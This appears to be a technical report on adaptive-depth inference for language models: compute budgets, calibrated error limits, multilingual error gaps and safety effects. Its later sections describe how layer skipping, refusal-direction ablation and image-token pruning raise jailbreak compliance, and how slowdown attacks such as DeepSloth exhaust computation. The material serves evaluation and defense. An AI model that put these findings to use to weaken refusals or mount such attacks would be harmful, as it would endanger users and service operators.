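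If a model normally uses k experts, the remaining drift in the average number of experts used is k − 1 times the change in the share of scores that allow another expert. For this calculation, an expert's score is the lowest score among all experts up to and including its rank. With k = 8, a rise of 10 percentage points in that share adds 0.7 experts. An operator can log the share and reset the threshold when the share changes.

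### Limiting the cost

The burst in the example shows how different limits affect hard requests. Without control, 90% of tokens in easy requests and 10% in hard ones exit early:

| Policy | Work per second in the burst | Exits in easy requests | Exits in hard requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No control | 71.5 | 90% | 10% |
| Same fixed budget for every request | 44.5 | 74% | 74% |
| Feedback that holds the average | 44.5 | 90–100% | 60–65% |
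| Cap of 0.625 units per request | 52.0 | 90% | 50% |

A fixed budget makes the amount of computation predictable, but the model runs unnecessary layers on easy requests and too few on hard ones. How much this matters depends on how tight the budget is. Chen and colleagues cut the number of experts equally for every token in Qwen3-30B-A3B. With five experts per token instead of eight, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 93.9% on GSM8K and from 74.1% to 72.1% on AIME 2024, a much harder set of competition problems. With three, it fell to 88.5% on GSM8K and 40.0% on AIME.

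At about the same average, the best adaptive rule reached 90.4% and 42.9%, recovering about 3 of the 34 points lost on AIME. Across four models and eleven tests, the best adaptive rules scored from 0.5 points below to 0.7 points above a fixed number of experts when the budget was moderate, and 0.9 to 3.0 points above it when the budget was tight. An operator with a moderate budget can therefore fix the number of experts to keep computation predictable, with almost no loss in score.

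Feedback control adjusts the threshold to keep average computation steady, much as LongCat-Flash's controller does during training. In the burst, it would have to raise the overall exit rate from 38% to 74%, so more than a third of all tokens would exit early despite failing the original test. Answers to hard requests would suffer most, because those requests contain nearly all the tokens that had not been exiting early. Forced exits on a smaller scale already ruined the LayerSkip model's answers on GSM8K. A slow controller avoids some of this damage but reacts too late to limit computation at the start of the burst, while a fast one makes the quality of an answer depend on what other users are asking.

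A per-request cap doesn't affect easy requests or depend on traffic, but it restricts hard requests even when the servers are idle. It also has to suit the workload. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) tested fixed limits on written reasoning, which cap tokens rather than layers. With Qwen3-8B, a limit chosen on GSM8K lost 22.6% of the questions on MATH-500, a harder set. Such limits exceeded the allowed loss in 17 of 22 transfers from a task with shorter reasoning to one with longer reasoning. In the opposite direction, they exceeded it only once but saved 6.7% on average, compared with 24.3% for a limit chosen on the target task.

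A cap on each token's computation can be less strict. With Li and colleagues' relative score, the j-th ranked expert's share is at most 1/j, because the experts ranked above it have probabilities at least as high. A fifth expert's share is therefore at most 0.2, which is below their threshold of about 0.203, so no token can use more than four experts in a layer. That is 25% above the planned average of 3.2.

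Li also mentions admission control, which delays or rejects requests when the servers are full. The model can then use as much computation on a hard request as its exit rule requires, and users wait longer instead of getting worse outputs. With a capacity of 50.5 units, the service in the example could accept about 71 of every 100 requests during the burst.

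## Can the errors from stopping early be kept within a stated limit?

A cap on computation limits how much computation each answer uses, but not how often the answer is wrong. To limit errors, an operator has to know how often a token that passes the exit rule differs from the one the full-depth model would have produced. A confidence threshold doesn't provide this rate, because early exits at a threshold of 0.9 could be right far less than 90% of the time.

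### Confident and wrong

*Beyond Greedy Exits* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) examined the 24-layer BERT-large on QNLI, a test of whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The first three layers mostly gave both labels a probability near 0.5. At layer 4, about 12% of the inputs had a probability above 0.7 for the wrong label. With an exit threshold of 0.7, nearly all of these inputs would exit there with the wrong label.

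Large language models have the same problem. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, tested four 32-layer Llama models. When exits were allowed from every layer, no threshold preserved accuracy, because the early layers were too often confident in wrong answers. The researchers therefore allowed exits only from layer 16 onward.

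In a generated answer, a wrong token also becomes part of the context for all later ones. If each of 200 tokens had a 1% chance of an error that ruins the answer, only 0.99^200, or 13%, of the answers would survive. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that this is too pessimistic because grammar and context determine most tokens, and a few key tokens carry most of the risk. With k key tokens among n, the chance of a good answer is

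(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_other)^(n−k)

where e_key and e_other are the two error rates. If only 10 of the 200 tokens are key tokens, with an error rate of 1%, and errors elsewhere do no harm, 90% of the answers survive. But an average error rate of 1% over all 200 tokens means two errors per answer. If both fall on the key tokens, e_key is 20% and only 11% of the answers survive. The average error per token therefore reveals little about the quality of whole answers.

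*Just on Time* (2026) found such key tokens in diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. When the system stopped updating a token too early, it sometimes locked in a wrong arithmetic operator or intermediate value, and the rest of the solution then followed from that mistake.

### Agreement and correctness

An operator can limit either how often early exit disagrees with the full-depth model or how many correct answers it loses. If the full-depth model is right on 90% of inputs and early exit changes the answer on 5%, accuracy with early exit lies between 85% and 95%. Accuracy can rise because later layers sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, which researchers call overthinking.

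When Wynn and colleagues placed mislabeled examples before the question, accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer and fell in later ones, a case of overthinking. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* searched for a good combination of layers for each input. The combinations that corrected a wrong answer tended to be shorter than those that preserved a right one.

Disagreement with the full-depth model is easier to measure, since that model's outputs serve as the reference and the data needs no labels. For generated text, the measure also depends on what counts as a difference. Schuster and colleagues give the example of two texts that call a concert "wonderful and long" and "long and wonderful". The meaning is the same although the tokens differ, so CALM compares whole texts.

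### Confident Adaptive Transformers

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Accelerated Inference via Confident Adaptive Transformers*, developed an early guarantee of this kind for models that classify text or predict a number. The user chooses a tolerance ε. For a new input X, the early-exit model G then has to agree with the full-depth model F with probability

P(G(X) = F(X)) ≥ 1 − ε

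After each layer, a small network estimates whether the current prediction matches the final one. It uses the layer's vector, the earlier predictions and, for classification, the probabilities. Calibration then sets the threshold for this score:

1. The system runs each calibration input through all the layers.
2. It finds the layers whose prediction differs from the final one and records the highest score among them. Inputs without such layers drop out.
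3. It sets the threshold so that at most a share ε of these highest scores lies above it, with a small correction for the size of the sample.

With 99 recorded scores and a tolerance of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest. A new input can exit with a different prediction only if its own highest score is above the threshold. If the input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. This limit holds even if the scores are poor, though the model then exits later.

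Using one score per input avoids having to divide the error limit among exits. Calibrating the 23 early exits of a 24-layer model separately would require splitting the 5% between them, leaving about 0.2% for each. Without this division, the errors can add up. If each of five exits is confidently wrong on a different 2% of inputs, a model that stops at the first confident exit can be wrong on 10%.

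Habib and Shihab measured this effect in *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (2026) using prediction sets, which list the plausible answers. The sets were supposed to contain the right answer 90% of the time, but when each exit was calibrated separately, they did so only 81.4% of the time across eight combinations of a language task and a BERT-type model. The paper's fix uses each possible answer's worst score so far and calibrates once for the whole path. This raised coverage to 90.1%, but it also raised running time from 51% to 71% of the full-depth model's. The fix brought almost no benefit for models that choose from a full vocabulary. Their sets contained 7,162 to 9,620 tokens on average, and nearly all examples ran through every layer.

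### A limit for whole texts

In CALM, Schuster and colleagues extended the guarantee from single predictions to generated text. The user sets a limit, δ, on either the average difference from the full-depth model's output or the average loss of quality, measured against human-written references. The limit holds with 95% probability over the random choice of calibration inputs.

The system tests thresholds from the strictest downward. For each one, it measures the average difference d on n calibration inputs. If d is below δ, Hoeffding's inequality gives

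p = e^(−2n(δ − d)²)

The value p is an upper bound on the probability of measuring a difference as low as d if the true average were above δ. The system tests thresholds in a fixed order, accepts each one if its p is at most 0.05, and stops at the first one that fails. If none passes, it runs the full-depth model. Testing many thresholds independently would give a bad one more chances to pass by luck. With a fixed order, the system can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes, which has a probability of at most 5%.

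Solving for the difference between the limit and the measured value gives the required margin:

δ − d ≥ √(ln 20 / 2n)

To certify at most 5% disagreement, an operator would need these results:

| Calibration inputs | Margin | Highest disagreement that passes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 12.2 points | None |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 3.8% |

With fewer than 600 inputs, even a measured disagreement of zero would fail. Halving the margin takes four times as many inputs.

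Hoeffding's inequality applies to any score between 0 and 1, so it is strict when errors are rare. If each output either agrees or disagrees, an exact binomial test allows up to 38 disagreements among 1,000 inputs, or one among 100. CALM also used a tighter bound than Hoeffding's in practice.

CALM's experiments used about 8,000 calibration inputs. *Fast yet Safe* (Jazbec, Timans and colleagues, 2024) repeated them with 100 and 1,000 inputs and a different bound. This bound saved more layers than CALM's test under the same guarantee. One reason is that cases where an early exit does better than the full-depth model can offset cases where it does worse, whereas CALM counts the better cases as zero.

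They also studied a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over possible calibration sets instead of with high probability for the one actually used. For losses of at most 1, it requires

(nd + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ δ

With 100 inputs and a limit of 5%, this allows four disagreements. Across four image classifiers, stopping early with a 5% limit on lost accuracy reduced the number of layers used by about 61% under this guarantee and by 46% under one that holds with 90% probability.

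Both versions assume that predictions improve with depth on average, but misleading examples can break this assumption. Wynn and colleagues found that the risk did not rise or fall steadily with the threshold, so they used the same testing framework as CALM, which doesn't need the assumption.

### Adjusting the threshold during use

*Beyond Greedy Exits* changes the threshold as new inputs arrive. It multiplies the confidence c_i at layer i by a learned reliability score g_i, which is meant to estimate whether that confidence is justified. The model exits when

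c_i × g_i ≥ τ

A confidence of 0.95 with a reliability of 0.6 gives 0.57, which would not pass a threshold of 0.7. The system chooses τ from ten values between 0.5 and 1. After an input leaves at layer i of L, it computes the reward

c_i g_i − (ε / L) i

where ε is the tolerated loss and the second term penalizes late exits. The system mostly uses the threshold with the highest average reward so far, but it also tries those it has rarely used. This is a standard method for what statisticians call a multi-armed bandit problem, and it needs no labels.

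Bajpai and Hanawal's early-exit method made BERT-large 1.85 times as fast on average when handling one request at a time, and the model scored 0.2 to 0.6 points higher on six tests than at full depth. With the same method, T5-large was 2.10 times as fast and lost 0.04 to 0.94 points on summarization, question answering and translation. In the same comparison, CALM made T5-large 1.70 times as fast, with a loss of 0.9 to 2.1 points.

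To test a change in the inputs, they added noise to the images given to BLIP-2, a model that had learned to write captions from clean ones. The scores are BLEU-4, which measures overlap with reference captions:

| Noise level | Full-depth model | *Beyond Greedy Exits* | CALM |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 43.1 | 41.3 | 39.1 |
| 0.5 | 39.8 | 38.2 | 34.8 |
| 1.0 | 36.4 | 35.0 | 31.5 |

The adaptive threshold stayed within two points of the full-depth model, while CALM's loss grew from 4.0 to 4.9 points. All five early-exit methods in this test ran faster on noisier images, so they used less computation when the task was harder.

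The method also has a theorem that limits the added risk to ε after enough inputs. But the theorem assumes that g_i is close to the true probability of a correct prediction, which may not hold when the inputs change. Training raises g_i for inputs with a low prediction error, but it doesn't require that 80% of the predictions with a score of 0.8 be right. Without labels, the system also can't detect when the score is no longer reliable. The good results with noisy images therefore don't guarantee that the risk will stay within ε under other changes.

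With a 1% limit on the loss in dialogue summary quality, Bajpai and Hanawal report losses of 1.5% for their own method, 4.2% for the method from *Fast yet Safe*, 4.3% for CALM and 8.1% for a fourth method. They conclude that all four exceeded the limit, but these percentages are relative to the full-depth score. On the ROUGE-L scale, their method lost 0.7 of 48.8 points, which would satisfy a limit of one point, while the others lost at least 2.0. CALM should exceed its limit in at most 5% of calibrations if the calibration and test inputs come from the same source. Its large excess here suggests that the inputs came from different sources or that the comparison did not apply CALM's test as designed.

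### What a limit on the average leaves out

Calibration limits the average error over inputs like those in the calibration set. Any single answer can still differ completely from the full-depth model's, and a small group of inputs can have a much higher error rate than the rest. Suppose 95% of requests are in English and 5% are in Swahili, and the early-exit answer differs from the full-depth answer on 2% of the English requests and 40% of the Swahili ones. The average is 3.9%, so the system meets a limit of 5%.

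Wynn and colleagues found a similar failure in their own method. To limit the harm from misleading examples in a prompt, they compared an early-exit model given the examples with a full-depth model that wasn't. If no layer was confident enough, the system ignored the examples. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect examples, the average loss stayed within the limit for all four models and eight classification tasks. Among the prompts with incorrect examples alone, it could exceed the limit, because gains from the correct examples had offset the losses in the overall average. Even a stricter version that didn't let gains offset losses could exceed the limit in this group.

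If the groups are known, an operator can calibrate for each one separately, but each group needs its own calibration inputs. With Hoeffding's bound, ten languages would need 10,000 inputs in total for a margin of 3.9 points each. *SAFE-KD* (2026), a method for image models, instead groups inputs by where they exit and limits the error at each exit. This can reveal an exit with a high error rate even when the overall rate is low. For example, if 10% of inputs exit at layer 4 and half of those are wrong, they add only five points to the overall error.

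The guarantee doesn't cover adversarial inputs, because they don't come from the same source as the calibration data. An attacker can search for an input on which an early layer gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no strong guarantee for worst-case prompts.

Changes in how the operator runs the model can also invalidate the calibration. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested prediction sets for eight small language models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. The models ran with 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5, which makes the most probable answers even more probable. When calibration used the same settings, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time, against a target of 90%. When the thresholds came from other combinations of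 temperature and weight precision, the average fell to 63.9% and the worst result was 50.8%, even though the questions and the trained models were the same.

The size of the effect varied between models and tests, and some mismatches did little harm. The experiment did not involve early exit, but many exit rules also depend on output probabilities. An operator who quantizes a model or changes its temperature should therefore recalibrate. Calibrating on single requests also doesn't cover forced exits in a batch.

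### Errors across languages and groups

There is little direct evidence on whether early exit in language models causes more errors for some languages or groups of people than for others, but studies of how layers behave give some reason to expect it. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) compared confidence with accuracy at each layer. In English, the match improved through to the last layer, but in many other languages it was best in the late middle layers (from layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3) and then got worse. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) found that results also changed more erratically from layer to layer in languages with less training text. Using the same exit threshold for every language would therefore probably lead to different error rates.

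An accuracy test can miss some of the damage. In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), removing language-specific experts from late layers often made models answer in another language, especially for Bengali and Swahili, but hardly changed their accuracy on math problems. Early exit also skips late layers, so it might have the same effect, but the study did not test this.

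Results from speech and images suggest that stopping early can also reduce differences in errors between groups. *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically* (2025) reports that using an earlier encoder layer improved speech recognition in five of seven languages with little training data. In one Javanese example, the last layer replaced more of the speech with Indonesian words than the earlier layer did. *Fair Multi-Exit Framework for Facial Attribute Classification* (2023) found that differences in errors between groups grew in deeper layers. Its early exits reduced a measure of these differences by 74.5%, with an average accuracy loss of less than 1.7%. Because early exit can widen or narrow the differences, an operator has to measure errors separately for each group.

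### Checking every early token

Self-speculative decoding needs no calibration because the later layers check every drafted token. With greedy decoding, a poor draft therefore slows generation but doesn't change the answer, even for rare languages and adversarial prompts.

Differences between languages then show up in speed. *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (2025) used a small Qwen2.5 model to draft solutions to school math problems and a larger one to check them. The share of accepted drafts differed by 13% between the fastest and slowest languages. Japanese had the lowest accuracy and the smallest speedup. In *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026), a pair of Qwen models was barely faster than ordinary decoding for most languages with little training text.

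A changed workload also mainly affects speed. *ConfLayers* (2026) drafts by skipping a fixed set of layers. On Alpaca, a collection of instructions, it was 1.134 times as fast as ordinary decoding when the skipped layers were chosen for that task. It was 1.117 times as fast when it used one set for several tasks. With the same change, SWIFT, a competing method, fell from 1.035 to 0.998 times as fast as ordinary decoding, so it no longer saved time.

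Calibration and checking can also be combined. Jazbec and colleagues applied risk control to BiLD, a speculative method that keeps a draft token if the two models' probabilities are close enough. They calibrated how close the probabilities must be to limit the average loss in translation quality, and the system keeps more draft tokens than it would with exact checking.

Exact checking against the full-depth model reproduces that model's mistakes, including those where an earlier layer had the right answer and later layers changed it. In large batches, exact checking is also slow. Unchecked exits can still save computation there, but calibration limits only their average error.

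## Does skipping layers change how a model responds to harmful requests?

A limit on the average error gives little protection against harmful answers, because most requests are harmless. If 1% of requests are harmful and a model helps with 42% of them instead of 8%, only about one answer in 300 gets worse, so refusals need to be tested separately.

### The same model with and without skipping

In October 2026, *SafeDepth* compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with FlexiDepth and DiffSkip, two adaptive versions of it. An automated judge called WildGuard labeled the complete responses. Many of the prompts were jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, for example as fiction or role play, to get past the model's refusals. StrongREJECT contains undisguised harmful requests, and XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous. The last row is the paper's own method, a router trained for safety:

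| Version | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, HarmBench jailbreaks | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Refusals, XSTest | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full-depth model | 8.33% | 9.00% | 0.32% | 4.40% | 66.95% |
| FlexiDepth | 41.67% | 55.44% | 1.60% | 12.00% | 65.52% |
| DiffSkip | 31.25% | 45.56% | 2.24% | 12.00% | 63.43% |
| SafeDepth | 30.21% | 25.25% | 0.92% | 4.00% | 58.79% |

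A model that skipped layers with FlexiDepth gave harmful answers to five times as many WildJailbreak prompts as the full-depth model, but scored only 1.4 points lower on MMLU. (Luo and colleagues measured a larger MMLU loss with a version of FlexiDepth that skipped 8 layers.) The model still responded safely to nearly all the undisguised harmful requests in StrongREJECT, so skipping mainly weakened its resistance to jailbreaks.

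Both adaptive models also refused more harmless questions on XSTest than the full-depth model did. They refused fewer of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, 5.5% and 7.8% compared with 21.9% at full depth. A greater willingness to answer could explain the WildJailbreak results, but not the extra refusals on XSTest.

The main prompt set is small. The WildJailbreak rates correspond to 8, 40 and 30 harmful answers out of 96. The 95% interval is about 4 to 16% for the full-depth model and 32 to 52% for FlexiDepth, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The increase is even larger on the HarmBench jailbreaks, which apparently include about 1,600 prompts.

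DiffSkip's rate is harder to interpret because 92% of its WildJailbreak answers ended in repetitive loops. Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, warn that a safety judge can count broken text as harmful help if the text stays on topic and contains no refusal.

### Restoring the skipped layers

FlexiDepth could have become less safe because it skips layers or because of the data used to train its routers and adapters. To find out, *SafeDepth* forced the same trained model to run every layer it would otherwise have skipped, during prefill, decoding or both:

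| Layers restored in | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Refusals, XSTest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither phase | 41.67% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Prefill | 9.6% | 5.0% | 27.6% |
| Decoding | 36.4% | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| Both phases | 7.6% | 5.0% | 7.2% |

When every layer was restored, the WildJailbreak rate returned to about the full-depth level. FlexiDepth's training had left Llama's own weights unchanged, so the model could still refuse when all its layers ran. This suggests that skipping layers was the immediate cause of the change. The training data may still matter indirectly, because training determined which layers the router skips and what the adapters produce in their place. The experiment also can't separate the effect of removing a layer from the effect of the adapter that replaces it.

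The WildJailbreak rates with layers restored are consistent with a set of 250 prompts, not 96, so the rows may not be fully comparable. All four HarmBench rates are consistent with 159 prompts. On HarmBench, restoring the skipped layers during prefill reduced the number of harmful answers from 19 to 8, while restoring them during decoding raised it to 21.

Prefill may matter more because it produces the first token of the answer. *SafeDepth* cites a 2025 finding by Qi and colleagues that the effect of safety training can be concentrated in the first few generated tokens. Errors in the prompt's keys and values can also affect every later token. But restoring prefill alone also raised refusals on XSTest to 27.6%, so part of the improvement may come from the model refusing more often in general. Restoring both phases kept both kinds of error low.

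The effect of restoring computation also depends on which layer is restored and when. FlexiDepth can skip only layers 17 to 32, and the researchers restored these one at a time. Before restoration, 50.0% of the model's answers in this test were harmful. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 during prefill reduced the rate to 21.9%, but restoring layer 23 reduced it only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 had no effect. Restoring layer 18 only during decoding also had no effect. With some other layers, the rate rose.

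These rates are consistent with a test set of 32 prompts or a multiple of 32. If there were only 32, layer 18 changed nine answers, and chance would make the best results among the 16 layers look somewhat better than they are. The exact ranking of the layers is therefore uncertain, but the differences are large enough to suggest that the number of layers executed is a poor guide to safety.

### Recognizing a harmful request and refusing it

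A model can recognize that a request is harmful and still answer it. To test for recognition, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the vector of the last prompt token. At layer 16, the probe scored a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one 94.6% of the time. FlexiDepth runs every layer up to that point, so skipping could not have removed the information the probe used.

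Later layers still affected the answer. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the probe at layer 20 classified the prompt as harmful, but the model still gave a harmful answer. In one case, skipping layer 21 turned a refusal to write disinformation into a compliant answer. WildGuard and a second judge agreed on six such reversals, and on one case where running a skipped layer restored a refusal. Another 170 refusals stayed the same when one layer changed, so changing a single layer can reverse a refusal but rarely does.

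Azizi and colleagues found the same separation in looped models, which can run fewer passes without changing their weights. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking normally runs its layers four times. With two passes, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 77.5% to 69.2%. Across 260 harmful prompts, the share of answers that helped with the request rose from 3.8% to 20.5%, excluding the few answers that were broken text. A probe could identify harmful requests almost as well after one pass as after four.

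They also computed a refusal direction, the average vector for prompts the model refused minus the average for prompts it answered. Removing this direction at full depth reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 95% to 13% in Ouro-1.4B. Refusals fell less in the Thinking versions, from 98% to 75% in the one with 1.4 billion weights and from 95% to 89% in the one with 2.6 billion, so a single direction does not fully explain refusals in those models.

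The larger Thinking model was also much safer at half depth, where it helped with 5.4% of harmful requests, compared with 3.5% at full depth. With one pass, it helped with 34.4%. Its refusal direction after one pass was already closer to its final direction than the smaller models' were to theirs.

An early-exit rule doesn't automatically protect a model against harmful requests. At the setting that stopped Ouro-1.4B-Thinking earliest, the model used an average of 2.44 passes for harmful prompts and 2.40 for harmless ones. The difference was at most 0.058 passes across all models and thresholds. The rule stops the model when there are signs that further passes would not help, and a prediction can be stable even when it begins a harmful answer.

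### Why deleting layers gives a different pattern

When layers are removed from an ordinary model without retraining, it tends to lose other abilities before it stops refusing harmful requests. Azizi and colleagues deleted 2 of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, and the model kept 63% of its GSM8K accuracy but 89% of the difference between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts. Only 35% of its answers to harmful prompts were coherent enough to count, so the 89% figure comes from a small and possibly unusual subset.

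Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, deleted between an eighth and a quarter of the layers of four small models. The models refused 66 to 97% of unsafe XSTest prompts before the deletion and 29 to 51% afterward. Their math and function-calling scores fell even further, to at most 7% of the original scores. The study detected refusals by searching for typical phrases and didn't judge whether the other answers were harmful. A model that can barely answer may refuse fewer harmful requests without giving more usable help with them.

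Retraining can restore other abilities without restoring refusals. When Dhoka and colleagues retrained the shortened Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture without safety examples, it recovered 58% of its original function-calling score. But it refused only 50% of unsafe prompts, down from 97% before the layers were removed, and 6% of harmless prompts, down from 51%. Retraining on a mixture with safety examples brought back both the refusals of unsafe prompts and the excessive refusals of harmless ones.

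This may explain why FlexiDepth kept its knowledge but became less safe. It is trained to predict the next token accurately with fewer layers, which does not necessarily preserve its refusals of jailbreaks. Looped models can also stay fluent with fewer passes, so when they fail to refuse, they are more likely than a damaged model to give a usable harmful answer.

### Training for safety at reduced depth

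SafeDepth trains a router to choose between the full layer and an adapter at all 32 layers. The router receives the token's vector, the layer number and the phase, so it can treat prefill and decoding differently. Training first teaches it to save computation while staying close to the full-depth model's predictions. It then looks for routing decisions that affect safety:

1. If a response is harmful, the system changes the decision at one layer for all prompt tokens and generates a new response.
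2. If that makes the response safe, it goes back to the original route and tests the change on one token at a time.
3. If no single change works, it tests combinations.

The changes can go in either direction, from skipping to running a layer or the reverse. Training then minimizes

−log (Σ exp(S_G) over successful changes / Σ exp(S_G) over all tested changes)

where S_G is the router's score for change G. This raises the scores of successful changes relative to the others. Harmless requests serve as controls so that the router doesn't simply learn to produce more refusals. After training, the router needs no search or safety judge to choose a route.

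SafeDepth is safer than FlexiDepth but still much less safe than the full-depth model. On WildJailbreak, it gave 29 harmful answers out of 96, compared with 30 for DiffSkip and 40 for FlexiDepth. Its 95% interval, about 22 to 40%, overlaps FlexiDepth's. The evidence is stronger on the HarmBench jailbreaks, where the rate of harmful answers was 55.4% for FlexiDepth, 25.3% for SafeDepth and 9.0% for the full-depth model.

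SafeDepth's MMLU accuracy was 8.2 points below the full-depth model's and 6.7 below FlexiDepth's, but it scored slightly higher than the full-depth model on HumanEval+, a coding test. The paper gives no MMLU result for the router before safety training, so the MMLU loss may also come from allowing skips in the first 16 layers.

The safety stage itself reduced refusals on XSTest from 15.2% to 4.0%. It also lowered the GSM8K score by 1.1 points and increased computation by about 5%. The paper reports that harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from 46.8% to 30.2%, but the first figure is consistent with a sample of 250 prompts and the second with a sample of 96, so the size of this improvement is uncertain.

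Azizi and colleagues applied safety training to looped models after a randomly chosen number of passes. With two passes, Ouro-1.4B then helped with 1.2% of harmful prompts, down from 23.6%. Ordinary safety training, applied only after the last pass, reached the same rate but made the model refuse 44.9% of harmless prompts. With random-depth training, the model refused 27.5% of them, still well above the original 15.1%. Full-depth accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 78.3%.

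A related method protects parts of each layer instead of whole layers. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that removes different channels (entries of the vectors inside a layer) depending on the input. When the system removed 30% of the channels, keeping the channels most active on harmful prompts raised one model's refusal rate from 38% to 57%. But the study counts the unpruned model as always correct, so it doesn't measure how safe that model is.

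### Dropped image tokens and early exits in the image encoder

Token pruning can also weaken refusals, though the measured effect is smaller. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on jailbreaks that combine images and text. The model complied with 54.0% of them without pruning, and with 59.8 to 63.2% when three quarters of the image tokens were removed, depending on which of six methods was used. These methods lowered its average score on ordinary tasks by 0.2 to 3.4 points. Random pruning left the compliance rate almost unchanged, at 52.7%, so which tokens are removed seems to matter more than how many.

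Wang and colleagues suggest that the six methods discard harmless background and so concentrate the model's attention on objects or text that carry the harmful content. In a test of one method, spreading attention more evenly lowered compliance from 65% to 58%. Their remedy replaces a tenth of the kept tokens with randomly chosen dropped ones and shifts some attention to the restored tokens. It reduced compliance to 44.8–50.2% across the five methods they tested, with little change in scores on ordinary tasks. The model they used already complied with most of the jailbreaks, so these results may not carry over to one with stronger refusals.

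Early exits in an image encoder can affect refusals even when the language model runs all its layers. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) paired harmful text with harmless images and took the image vectors from different layers of LLaVA-1.5's 24-layer encoder. On 100 prompts, an average of 48.5% of answers were harmful with vectors from layers 17 to 24, compared with 70.0% for layers 9 to 16 and 75.4% for layers 1 to 8. On another prompt set, the averages ranged only from 48.6% to 53.8%.

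The researchers attribute the effect to vectors unlike those the language model received in training. FlexiDepth's adapters might cause a similar problem. Further safety training on vectors from the earlier layers reduced harmful answers in LLaVA-1.5, which suggests that a model can learn to refuse harmful requests when it receives such vectors.

### Testing one configuration and deploying another

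Adding FlexiDepth to Llama-3-8B changes its MMLU score only slightly, but the model then answers five times as many jailbreaks. An operator who relied on the full-depth model's safety results and reran only MMLU would miss this increase. The operator has to repeat the safety test with the routers, thresholds and pruning settings that users will get.

With vSkipper, GateSkip or forced exits, other users' requests affect how many layers process a request. A safety test on a quiet server could miss less safe behavior that appears under load, so testing needs to cover the busiest conditions as well as single requests.

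Safeguards can also become less effective at lower depth. In a separate test, Azizi and colleagues found that Ouro-2.6B-Thinking at full depth helped with 8.0% of harmful prompts without a jailbreak template and 71.7% with the strongest one. With one pass, the rates were 44.7% and 83.0%. The researchers recommend reporting safety across the range of depths rather than only at full depth.

It takes about 900 prompts per configuration to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harmful-answer rates of 8% and 12%, if each configuration is tested on a separate sample. The test also needs harmless prompts, since a model can achieve a low harmful-answer rate by refusing nearly everything.

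Running prefill at full depth is a possible safeguard but gives up the savings that most easily shortened running time. It also made FlexiDepth refuse more than a quarter of the harmless questions on XSTest. AVERT already runs the prompt and the first two decoding steps at full depth, which might help preserve refusals, although its quality tests don't establish this.

Self-speculative decoding with greedy token choice keeps the full-depth model's refusals. If the method requires retraining, as LayerSkip does, the developer has to repeat the safety test on the retrained model.

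## Can outsiders exploit a cost that depends on the input?

If the amount of computation depends on the input, an outsider can cause harm without getting a harmful answer from the model. They can send inputs designed to use as much computation as possible, or they may learn something about another user's text just by observing how long the model takes.

### Inputs that cancel the saving

A slowdown attack can use a single input of ordinary size that causes far more internal work than a similar harmless one, as Gu, Gao and colleagues explain in their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (September 2026). Limits on the number and size of requests therefore don't stop it. The model may still give its usual answer, so checking accuracy alone can miss the attack.

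The early tests were on image classifiers. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, introduced DeepSloth, an attack that changes images too slightly for people to notice. They measured its effect by the area under a curve that plots the share of images that have exited against the share of the full computation used. The area is close to 1 if nearly all images exit immediately and 0 if none exits early. DeepSloth reduced it by 90 to 100%, but a reduction this large required full knowledge of the model and a separate change for each image. A single change reused for many images reduced the area by only 5 to 45%.

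Ordinary adversarial images, which are designed to cause wrong answers rather than slow a model down, often made these models exit earlier. One such attack lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-56 classifier from 87% to 1% but raised the area from 0.52 to 0.82, because the early exits produced wrong answers with high confidence.

Later attacks did the same to text classifiers. Gu and colleagues report that SAME (2023) made multi-exit BERT-type models up to five times slower. No-Skim increased FLOPs two to three times in models that drop unimportant tokens, without changing the predicted label. DeSparsify increased computation by 44 to 100% in image transformers that prune tokens, also without changing the prediction.

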